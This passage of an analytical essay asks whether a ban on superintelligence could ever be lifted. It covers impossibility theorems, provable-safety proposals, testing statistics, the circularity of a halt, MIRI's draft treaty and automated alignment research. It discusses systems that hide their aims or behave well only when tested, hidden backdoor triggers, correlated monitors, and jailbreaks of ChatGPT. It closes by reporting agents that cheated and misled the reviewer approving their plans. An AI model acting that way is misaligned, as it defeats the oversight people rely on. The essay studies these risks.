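thezvi read the text he signed as roughly "not under anything like present conditions". He would let a developer proceed after making a strong case that doing so was wise. Jeffrey Ladish, another signatory he quotes, thought it would be insane to develop superintelligence "under intense competitive pressures, with anything like our current level of understanding". The first half of that is about competence and the second is about science, and nothing in the statement made Ladish choose between them. Someone who knew only that Bengio, Fry, Moore and Ladish had signed would have no way to tell them apart.

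### Wanting "never" while thinking safety is possible

The thesis can also fail in the other direction, because someone can support a permanent ban without believing that safe superintelligence is impossible. Suppose her diagnosis is competence, and she thinks that a patient, well-run institution could build it safely but that no such institution exists or is likely to. She might read a clause such as "until scientists agree that it is safe" and ask who would count the scientists, who would pay them, and what would happen to those who said no. If she expects a company or government to declare the condition met as soon as that becomes profitable, she has good reason to prefer a ban with no reopening condition.

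Some real advocates share parts of her worry. Kokotajlo remembers hearing people at OpenAI say, in effect, that they needed to "sell the public on AGI", because otherwise the public would be angry and would not let them build it. Anyone who remembers that might wonder whether "strong public buy-in" is a safeguard or just something for companies to achieve through marketing. According to Viet Nam News, Yampolskiy told his audience in Seoul that it is "obviously a conflict of interest for someone to self-regulate", and he wants outside government agencies to check what companies build. A person who distrusted those agencies as much as he distrusts the companies would have nobody left to do the checking.

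An unconditional demand can also rest on a reason that might stop being true. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June 2026, calls an international prohibition "the only solution". Its reason is that there is "no technical solution in sight" for keeping humans in control, because AI capabilities are outpacing research into understanding and controlling them. Someone who thinks control is impossible could write that, but so could someone who thinks researchers need another fifty years. If anything, "in sight" fits the second view better.

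### A worked example

The following example shows how to reason about how much a clause should change an outsider's mind. Its numbers are invented and don't estimate what real advocates think.

In a hypothetical group of 100 advocates of halting AI, 20 hold the impossibility diagnosis and 80 hold some other view. Before we see an advocate's clause, the chance that they hold the impossibility diagnosis is therefore 0.2. Each advocate writes either a conditional clause or a "never" clause. Half of the impossibility group write a conditional clause, as Yampolskiy does, and so do 90% of the others.

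That makes 10 conditional clauses from the impossibility group and 72 from everyone else. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(impossibility | conditional) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.82 ≈ 0.12.

The remaining 18 advocates write "never". Ten of them are from the impossibility group and eight are not, so

P(impossibility | never) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56.

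A conditional clause lowers the probability that its writer belongs to the impossibility group from 0.20 to about 0.12. A "never" clause raises it to about 0.56, which is only slightly better than even. "Never" is more informative because so few people outside the group would write it. The impossibility group is five times as likely as everyone else to write "never" (0.5 against 0.1), while everyone else is only 1.8 times as likely to write a conditional clause (0.9 against 0.5). Most people would write a conditional clause whatever they believe, so it is weak evidence of their views.

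The result depends heavily on the assumed share of each group that writes "never". The table varies these shares and keeps the starting probability at 20%.

| Impossibility group who write "never" | Others who write "never" | Chance of impossibility after a conditional clause | Chance of impossibility after "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 12% | 56% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 29% |
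| 20% | 30% | 22% | 14% |

The second row shows what happens if Yampolskiy is typical and most people who think control is impossible are happy to write "until". The third shows what happens if distrust of judges, fear for jobs and similar worries lead more of the other advocates to write "never". The last row combines the two changes, which reverses the inference. An advocate who writes "never" is now *less* likely than average to think control is impossible, because those who think so see no need to insist on the word.

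Only a survey of advocates could show which row is closest to the truth. Yampolskiy's conditional clause and Stop AI's mixed reasons both give reason to doubt the first row, though a few public figures are a poor sample. The inference from clause to belief is even weaker for people who only signed a text. It depends on how readily each group would sign, and people with very different diagnoses signed the 2025 statement.

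### Better questions to ask an advocate

Asking advocates directly whether they would support going ahead if the condition held tomorrow would usually reveal more than the clause does. Yampolskiy has already said yes. Judging from his comment, Moore might well say no, which would mean he has reasons beyond control that the scientific condition doesn't capture. Asking whether the answer depends on who would build the system would also help, because it would bring out concerns about the builders' competence that a purely scientific condition would hide.

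One can also ask advocates how likely they think the condition is to be met within, say, fifty years. Yampolskiy and Bengio both want scientists to show how to control superintelligence before anyone builds it, but they would presumably give very different probabilities. An advocate who answers close to zero either thinks the condition is impossible to meet in practice or is deeply pessimistic about institutions, and a follow-up question could settle which.

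Advocates can also say what evidence would change their minds. "A proof that it is safe" is a poor answer if the person believes that no such proof can exist. A better answer would name something that could turn out either way, such as whether a control method that works on one generation of AI systems still works on the next, much more capable generation. If people who want a permanent ban can't think of any result that would change their minds, their objection probably isn't about the state of the science.

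Finally, whether a proposal's authors fund, carry out or at least support work towards the condition is evidence of what they believe. Spending years or money on that work is stronger evidence than writing "until". Still, people can support the work without expecting it to succeed. Yampolskiy told UofL News that he fully supports research into how large neural networks function, and also research into why controlling AI might be impossible. Nor does opposing such work mean that someone thinks the problem is insoluble. Yampolskiy warned Fridman that progress in explaining AI systems could make it much easier for those systems to improve themselves. Someone who shared that fear could refuse to fund the research while companies were still racing, but want to pay for a great deal of it once they had stopped.

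## Could an AI system be proven safe?

Yampolskiy doubts that anyone will ever prove superintelligence safe. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as proof. A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion must follow from stated assumptions. A statistical bound shows, at some level of confidence, that the probability of harm is below a given figure. A safety case only has to persuade a regulator.

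Ordinary engineering often meets one of these standards without meeting the others. Airliners satisfy regulators and very rarely crash, but nobody has mathematically proven that a particular one will stay in the air. An "until proven safe" clause could therefore be demanding or impossible to meet, depending on which meaning the judge applies.

### Why no program can check every program

The best-known argument against mathematically proving an AI system safe starts from the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Suppose a checker could. A programmer could then write a second program that takes any program's code, uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code as input, and does the opposite of the prediction.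 When the second program is run on its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts it will do, so the checker is wrong.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends the result to every *non-trivial* property of a program's behaviour, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description. For example, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that whether a program has at most 100 states is decidable. But safety concerns behaviour, so the theorem applies to it.

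Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose an algorithm, Harm(*R*, *D*), always decides correctly whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something that harms humans.
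3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if *T* stops. So it harms humans if *T* halts on *I*, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* halts on *I*. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Harm therefore cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program and that its input is as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can block a superintelligence whenever it would cause harm and let it run otherwise.

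Their practical conclusion is milder than their title. They write that, at best, people will have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. thezvi, who asks for very low risk rather than zero risk, could accept that.

### Proving one program safe

The impossible checker has to work on every program, including those that people write to defeat it, but a developer only has to prove one program safe and can choose which one to write. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, made this objection soon after the original paper came out. It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, whose behavior anyone can predict. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical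 statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this, so they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build one that doesn't, because people want only particular kinds of problems solved. But Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a restricted machine would be worth having. Engineers have formally verified software for tasks such as train scheduling, but a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and few limits on what it could compute.

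CSER is right on the logic, and it could have conceded more. A system that can run any program may still be easy to prove safe if nothing it computes can reach the outside world. The difficulty comes from letting the results affect people, as a useful superintelligence would often have to do. This could be an insurmountable engineering problem, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is.

Even a single program can be hard to prove safe, though. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have been unable to settle that conjecture since the eighteenth century, so nobody can currently prove the program safe, even though anyone can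 read its code. Developers have an advantage over the universal checker only if they write programs they can reason about.

Other recent impossibility results leave room for them to do so:

- *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some safe systems would therefore have no proof of their safety within the chosen rules.
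- *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier can certify every compliant case once the cases become complex enough, however much computing power it has.
- Pérez-Acle proves that a sound set of rules *n* bits long always omits some acceptable program of roughly the same length.

A regulator who insisted on proof would therefore have to reject some safe systems. That is a real drawback, but a single system that was proven safe could still meet a reopening condition. There may be no useful superintelligence that can be proven safe, though none of these theorems shows that.

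### Proofs that come with the code

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, has argued for requiring proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose first having neural networks discover useful knowledge and algorithms. Other AI tools would then extract what the networks had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. A global standard would require that powerful hardware run only code with a valid proof. The systems in use would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings Tegmark and Omohundro consider "far too messy" to verify easily.

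The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. People could let an untrusted AI system write both the code and the proof, because a small, trusted program could check every step. However intelligent the system was, it couldn't produce a valid proof of a false theorem.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is "coNP-complete". Roughly, that makes it as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for all values of its variables, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly in every case. The paper also argues that someone could hide a harmful trigger in a system so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code. Both problems would make it hard for an inspector who receives a finished system to work out whether it is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan partly answers this by requiring the developer to supply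 the proof. The inspector could then reject a system that came without one, even without finding out what was wrong with it.

Tegmark and Omohundro would keep humans in charge of writing the specification. In 2023 they thought the really hard steps were generating the code and proving that it met the specification. People had managed both for seL4, the core of a small operating system, but only with "gargantuan effort". Tegmark and Omohundro were betting that AI would soon make both steps routine.

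There is now some evidence for that bet. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used language models to help produce a machine-checked proof that PocketFlow, a small piece of software through which AI agents act on other systems, would enforce a fixed policy whatever the AI did. The proof treats the AI's actions as arbitrary and assumes nothing about its goals or intelligence, so in principle it would hold for a superintelligence.

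Proving that software will block an AI's forbidden actions avoids the halting problem because the software only has to stop actions that break a set policy, not predict whether the AI will cause harm. But the guarantee doesn't cover effects that bypass the software, such as those that exploit a bug in the operating system. It also doesn't cover deception, since an AI that talked an employee into acting on its behalf might never attempt a forbidden action itself.

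A reopening condition for superintelligence would need a much broader specification. Tegmark and Omohundro give "don't drive humanity extinct" as an example of a complex specification, and suggest starting with easier problems, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Solving those would be valuable even if nobody ever managed to write the harder specification, but it wouldn't settle whether to lift a ban on superintelligence.

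Finke considers provable guarantees as a condition for relaxing a halt, but notes that many people in AI development treat provably safe AI as intractable. He also suggests requiring that provably safe systems be able to deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. Without some such requirement, a program that just prints "I am not dangerous" would satisfy the condition.

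### Proofs about the physical world

Proofs about code are easier than proofs about people, weather or viruses. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) tried to deal with this by splitting a guarantee into three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then shows that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote the paper, as did Bengio and Russell.

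The obvious objection is that the world model might be wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Such a proof would need to describe what the product does inside a human body. If that description were wrong, the proof could be logically valid and people could still get ill. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more general version from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof might become irrelevant the next time physicists revised the laws of physics.

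Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers to this. They want the world model to include every relevant effect and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. An engineer who doesn't know how strong the wind will get can design a bridge for winds stronger than any on record. This helps with known uncertainties, but nobody can leave a margin for something they haven't thought of. Too much caution would also make the AI useless. If the model assumed that any sentence could provoke any reaction, no system that talked to people could be proven safe.

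They would also let the verifier work with many possible world models, each with its own probability. The result would then be an upper limit on the probability of harm, and this limit would depend on the probability people assigned to each model. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it gives up the certainty that made mathematical proof attractive.

The best reply from supporters of safety proofs is that testing also depends on assumptions about the world. A developer who releases a system after testing it assumes that the tests resemble real use. A formal world model at least states its assumptions explicitly, so critics can challenge them.

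Researchers are still working on how to prove an AI system safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative guarantees like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors as a goal, but says that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. These methods may work better on AI-written code and on the software around a model.

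### How many tests would be enough?

Without a proof, a developer could test the system many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough trials for this chance to be no more than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

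*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*,

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. If the system fails once along the way, the developer needs about 4.7/*p* trials in total, or 47,000 for the 1-in-10,000 standard.

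"95% confidence" here means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or more would pass the test by luck at most 5% of the time. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, the record shows at 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than about three times per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that such a car's failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles, but a car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37% chance of completing the million miles without a failure.

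Running three million trials may be feasible for a chatbot, but this kind of testing becomes hopeless if a failure would be a catastrophe and the system will be in constant use. Suppose people will use the system a billion times and want the total chance of a catastrophe to stay below 1%. The failure rate per use must then be below about 1 in 100 billion, which would take 300 billion trials without a failure to show. That is 300 times the number of real uses, and the ratio stays the same however many times people plan to use the system.

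Engineers usually reach such low figures by combining evidence about parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components that each fail less than once in *n* uses. If they fail independently, they will fail together less than once in *n*² uses. Two independent safeguards that each fail less than once in 1,000 uses would therefore fail together less than once in a million uses, and checking each would take only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

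AI monitors may not fail independently. Two monitors trained on the same data might miss the same attack, in which case the second would add almost no protection.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The calculation doesn't cover situations that never came up in testing. Suppose a system has passed 30,000 trials, which puts its failure rate in familiar situations below 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 real uses is of a kind the testers never tried, and the system always fails on those, its overall failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 900. More tests of familiar situations could never bring that upper limit below 1 in 1,000.

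New situations are likely because people react to the technology. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, so a safety record from the early years would no longer apply. They think powerful AI would itself create unprecedented situations, and that developers should assume conditions will change.

Some of the people using a system will try to break it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but Dalrymple and colleagues report that users got around its precautions within a day of release. Finke describes a later defence that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They broke many individual test cases, but no one broke all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke all ten within five days.

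Testing becomes much less informative if the system can tell that it is being tested. A dangerous system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass 30,000 trials, just as a safe one would. Passing would therefore give no reason to believe that the system was safe, and neither would passing another 3 million trials of the same kind.

In Pérez-Acle's simulations, testing caught accidental failures but usually missed deliberate ones. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch every unsafe one. He then wrote programs to defeat particular tests. Each program computed the test's verdict and did the opposite. Seven of his eight testing methods failed against the programs designed to defeat them, whatever time limit he set. The exception was running the program for the entire period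 that the safety rule covered.

How worrying this is depends on which of the two cases advanced AI resembles more. If its failures are like bugs, heavy testing would probably reveal many of them, though it could still miss rare ones. If training could produce a system that conceals its aims, testers would need another source of evidence, such as inspection of its internal workings. Dalrymple and colleagues think it is hard for any purely empirical approach to rule out such concealment.

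### Can anyone prove a negative?

In a November 2025 debate on the podcast Doom Debates, Tegmark and Dean Ball argued about what a regulator could reasonably ask for. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark wanted companies to have to satisfy independent experts before releasing a powerful system, as drug companies do. Ball objected that "you can't prove a negative". He said that the US aviation regulator asks manufacturers for affirmative statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and about how they manage risk, rather than for proof that the plane won't crash.

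Taken literally, Ball's slogan is false. Mathematicians prove negatives all the time, and a program with no instruction for deleting files, and no way to acquire one, will provably never delete a file. But the slogan is fair when applied to claims about everything a system might do in an open-ended world. Ball later used it to explain why nobody can honestly put the risk of an AI catastrophe at zero. Tegmark wasn't asking for zero risk, so this is a stronger objection to Yampolskiy's standard than to Tegmark's.

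Pérez-Acle gives Ball some unexpected support. He recommends that rule-writers who want certainty ask for something a program visibly does, such as recording an approval before it acts. A finite record can show whether the program did this, but no amount of observation can prove that a program will never do something.

Tegmark agreed with Ball about how aviation works, but said that a company's safety case has to demonstrate "the high level thing", such as how many hours a plane flies on average before a failure, and that the company can decide how to achieve this. His main example was nuclear power, where he said US law requires a company to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years before it may start building a reactor. Ball accepted this in principle but called the practice "considerably more complicated", because official guidelines also push companies towards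 some technologies and away from others.

Tegmark's and Ball's positions are more compatible than their exchange suggests, because Tegmark's figure depends on the kind of statement about parts that Ball described. Nobody could show the figure by testing, since the zero-failure calculation would require 30,000 years of operation without a meltdown, and the company needs the figure before it has built anything. The company therefore has to calculate the overall risk from what engineers know about pumps, valves and operators.

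AI developers can't yet do this for the most important part of the system, the trained neural network, because no one has measured the failure rates of its components. They can make well-supported statements about the software that surrounds a model, as Moon and Varshney did. For the network itself, researchers would first have to learn what the internal parts do and how they fail, which is the aim of interpretability research. Dalrymple and colleagues give an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had a better theory, the rate fell to less than 0.4% per decade.

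Ball's deeper worry was that AI systems are so general. A turbine blade has one job, so a regulator can list what it must withstand. An AI system that does legal work, biology and programming would need either a very long list or a regulator with very broad powers. He expected politics to add requirements that have little to do with catastrophe, such as a rule that a model must not cost people their jobs. Tegmark admitted that this could become very political, and said he would be happy to start with one light requirement: a good quantitative case that a system would not overthrow the US government.

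Ball was more open to specific tests. He said that if people who feared extinction could turn their concerns into an evaluation with an acceptable threshold, he would support it, and he expected companies to run it without a law requiring it. This would be a sensible first step, but a system that could recognise the evaluation might behave safely only to pass it.

The two men also gave very different estimates of the risk. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI at more than 90% if nobody regulated it. He cited a calculation with three students in which a popular method of overseeing superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at 0.01%, although The Cognitive Revolution reports that he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Neither figure would help a regulator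 much, since both depend on disputed assumptions about systems that don't exist. Tegmark thinks nobody could make a safety case for superintelligence yet, and would be content to wait 20 years for one.

### Which demands could be met?

Yampolskiy's demand for safety that is "a hundred percent indefinitely" is unattainable for anything that acts in the physical world. No finite number of tests can show that a failure rate is zero, and a proof relies on assumptions that might be false. Bridges and vaccines would fail the same standard, so an AI system's failure to meet it doesn't show that AI is uniquely uncontrollable.

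PauseAI's demand that safety "can be guaranteed" has the same problem if the group means it strictly. But the group might accept a proof that holds under assumptions that experts have examined and found convincing. Nobody can provide such a proof for a superintelligence today, but no theorem rules it out, so the condition might still be met.

A very low probability of catastrophe is also an open standard, as long as the judge accepts evidence other than test results. Developers would need a theory of why the system behaves as it does, good enough to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. It's hard to say how likely researchers are to find one. FLI's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" seems to require something like this, since a clean test record leaves room for reasonable doubt about a system that may detect when people are testing it.

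A condition that requires an approved safety case is the easiest to satisfy, because the regulator decides how much evidence is enough. The regulator could demand a probability bound that nobody will reach for fifty years, but it could also accept a few hundred pages of test results from a company that wants to launch next month. In the second case, development would resume with the danger largely unchanged.

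## Can the evidence be gathered while development is halted?

Even if a good theory of how superintelligence behaves is possible, researchers might be unable to develop or check it without building the system that the halt forbids. In that case, nobody could meet the reopening condition, even with excellent scientists and trustworthy institutions.

### The circularity objection

The objection has four steps:

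1. Governments may lift the halt only when there is good evidence that superintelligence will be safe.
2. Good evidence has to come from experiments on a superintelligent system, or on large parts of one.
3. The halt forbids anyone to build such a system or its large parts.
4. So nobody can gather the evidence while the halt lasts, and the halt cannot end.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the first three steps. Step 1 is just the reopening condition, so the critic can either argue that weaker systems can supply the evidence or write an exemption into the halt.

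Ball raised the objection in his opening statement against Tegmark. According to the transcript from The Cognitive Revolution, he said that researchers can't study the safety of superintelligence "speculatively" and have to build "at least big parts of it" and put it in a constrained setting. He expected governments to let a specially sanctioned group do this, which would give that group a monopoly, or create "a global governmental cartel of some kind". So Ball predicts an exception to step 3 for a favoured few rather than a permanent halt, and he thinks this could be dangerous too.

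Tegmark's comparison with medicines doesn't solve the problem. A drug company can run a clinical trial only because the law lets it make the drug first, whereas FLI's 2025 statement would prohibit development itself. A licence required only for release would avoid this circularity, but it would not protect against a system that was dangerous while still in the laboratory.

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that people rarely get a complex system right on the first try, so they need to see it misbehave, correct it and check whether the correction worked. A pause would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well. She treated the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of accidental pause. Researchers then had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, so they mostly did theory, and in her view much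 of it turned out to be useless or misleading.

That comparison is weaker now, because a halt that began today would leave researchers with far better models to study. These models still fail in ways their developers don't expect. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Researchers could spend years studying failures like that without training anything larger. Belrose could fairly answer that Anthropic learned of the problem by watching what its models did, which is the kind of feedback she wants to keep.

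### What weaker systems could show

Theory is the easiest kind of evidence to gather during a halt. A theorem such as Moon and Varshney's can cover systems nobody has built, but researchers would have to guess whether a future system would satisfy its assumptions.

Interpretability research doesn't need new models either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how little people understand existing models. Researchers can sometimes find features inside a network that correlate with particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. Even if researchers could explain today's networks completely, though, they would have to assume that more capable ones worked similarly.

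During the halt, researchers could partly test whether their methods carry over to larger models. They could develop a method on small models, write down what they expect it to find in a much larger existing model, and then check. If such predictions kept succeeding across a wide range of sizes, that would be evidence about the next size up. If they failed, that would be a strong warning.

Someone who thinks alignment problems grow smoothly with capability can extrapolate from a success on existing models with some confidence. But the MIRI team expects the hardest problems to appear only in systems much more capable than today's, and no experiment on existing models can rule that out.

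Other experiments imitate the relationship between people and a superintelligence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one in which a weak model acts as the teacher of a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong one for an AI that knows more than they do. If *W* is the weak model's performance, *S* is the strong model's performance after being taught, and *C* is the best the strong model could achieve, the score is

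(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

A score of 0 means that the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that it reached its full potential despite the poor teaching. The best method scored 0.97 on two small models. It also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks not used in its development, but only 0.47 on coding tasks. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic thought this might be because it had used a simple scoring method and tried only one idea.

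A bigger limitation is that the experimenters could calculate *C* only because they knew the right answers, and nobody would have an answer key for a superintelligence's hardest work. The experiment can identify promising ways to supervise a stronger system, but people would have to use them on a superintelligence without being able to calculate *C*.

### An exemption for one project

A monitored international project, which the MIRI team lists among its conditions for ending the halt, would get around step 3. Its scientists could train a system slightly more capable than the last, check whether it behaved as they had predicted, and stop if it didn't. Unlike the other replies, this would provide a way to gather evidence about systems more capable than today's.

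Going in small steps also addresses Belrose's concern that companies could jump far past any system researchers had tested if the halt ended all at once. She estimated that computing hardware's performance per dollar was doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 2^(10/2.5) = 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause. *An International Agreement* would restrict research into better AI chips, which should make the jump smaller.

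Even if the steps were small, the last test before superintelligence would be on a weaker system, so the decision to go ahead would have to rely on a forecast. Anyone who insists on step 2 as written should reject this approach, because on that view only a superintelligence, or a mostly built one, can show whether superintelligence is safe.

But without a halt, a company racing to build superintelligence would also have to build it before it had the evidence. The circularity objection is a good reason to doubt that a halt with a strict evidence condition would ever end, but not a reason to think that going ahead would be safe.

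The MIRI team answers Ball's fear of a monopoly by arguing that the current course is worse. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, the team writes, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" might control it, whereas a halt would give people time to set up better governance. This is persuasive if one company would win the race outright. But if several companies would build superintelligence at about the same time, a single sanctioned project could concentrate power more than the race would, and much would depend on who oversaw the project.

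### What research would MIRI's agreement allow?

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement*, is a hard case because it would ban large training runs and restrict some research, yet its authors hope for an alignment field that has been solving problems for years. None of its fifteen articles mentions alignment research by name, so a project's legality would depend on what its researchers did.

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make violations harder to detect. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research, and states could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

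For alignment researchers, that works out roughly as follows.

| What a researcher wants to do | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Run, test or inspect an existing model | Legal, with monitoring on larger clusters of chips |
| Train or retrain a model with less than 10^22 FLOP | Legal without approval, unless the research itself is restricted |
| Use more than that, but stay below the ceilings | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an official list |
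| Retrain an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP, or train a new one with more than 10^24 | Banned without a special exemption |
| Develop a training method that makes general-purpose AI much more capable | Restricted at any scale |

This leaves more room for research than the word "ban" suggests. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Researchers could keep studying these models even though nobody could lawfully train new ones of that size. They could also do a good deal of small-scale training, since 16 H100 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

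The main difficulty is that alignment research often makes AI more capable. Belrose thought alignment and capability were almost inseparable. One of her examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and turned hard-to-control language models into usable assistants. If somebody invented a comparable technique during the halt, officials might decide it fell under Article VIII. Even if they didn't, nobody could use it in a training run above 10^22 FLOP until officials had added it to the list of approved techniques.

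Article IV comes closest to answering Ball. It lets officials exempt activities such as "safety evaluations", including training runs above the ceiling. The head of the technical body would first have to deem the activity safe, and the United States or China could veto it. Officials could probably make that judgement for a model slightly larger than existing ones. For a much more capable model, they would have to declare the experiment safe before running it, even though its purpose was to find out whether such a system was safe. The circularity objection would then apply to single experiments as well as to the halt as a whole.

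No exemption could allow states to develop superintelligence itself, because Article I forbids this "by any means". Researchers could still meet the track-record condition during the halt, because it requires success at "alignment-related problems", which they could achieve on weaker systems. They might not be able to meet the separate condition about consensus.

### Could AI systems do the research?

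If AI systems could do most of the alignment research, a short pause might be enough. The MIRI team calls relying on this a gamble, because early systems might be too weak to help or too untrustworthy to use. It also wants to stop AI progress before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research. Such systems could undermine the limits on computing power by finding more efficient training algorithms. Governments would then have to police the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

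As of August 2025, the team thought existing models did not obviously have this ability. A year later, models could do at least some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten known failures in other models, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and shared their results.

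Chen and colleagues measured a method's success by the fraction of the gap it closed between a model's original score and a perfect score. They combined the fractions from several safety tests using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if at least one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the failures from 28 researchers with AI safety experience, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because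 the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Research like this would fit easily within MIRI's limits. Training with each method took about half an hour on one H200 chip, which is about as fast as an H100 and does at most around 10^15 operations a second. That comes to roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, about 1/5,000 of the level at which a training run needs approval. An inspector might have more trouble with the agents themselves, because an agent looking for a training method that makes models more honest does much the same things as one looking for a method that makes them more capable.

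A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to what a halt would need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early, only partly aligned version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised that version's alignment score to 65%, against 72% for the released model. So a weaker model can help align a stronger one, at least when the gap is small (the two scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability). Sonnet 5 was working to improve results on the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, so the result is weaker evidence about failures the audit would miss.

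Chen and colleagues confirmed that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of those cases, the agents reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight, they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of this affected the reported methods, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that was caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

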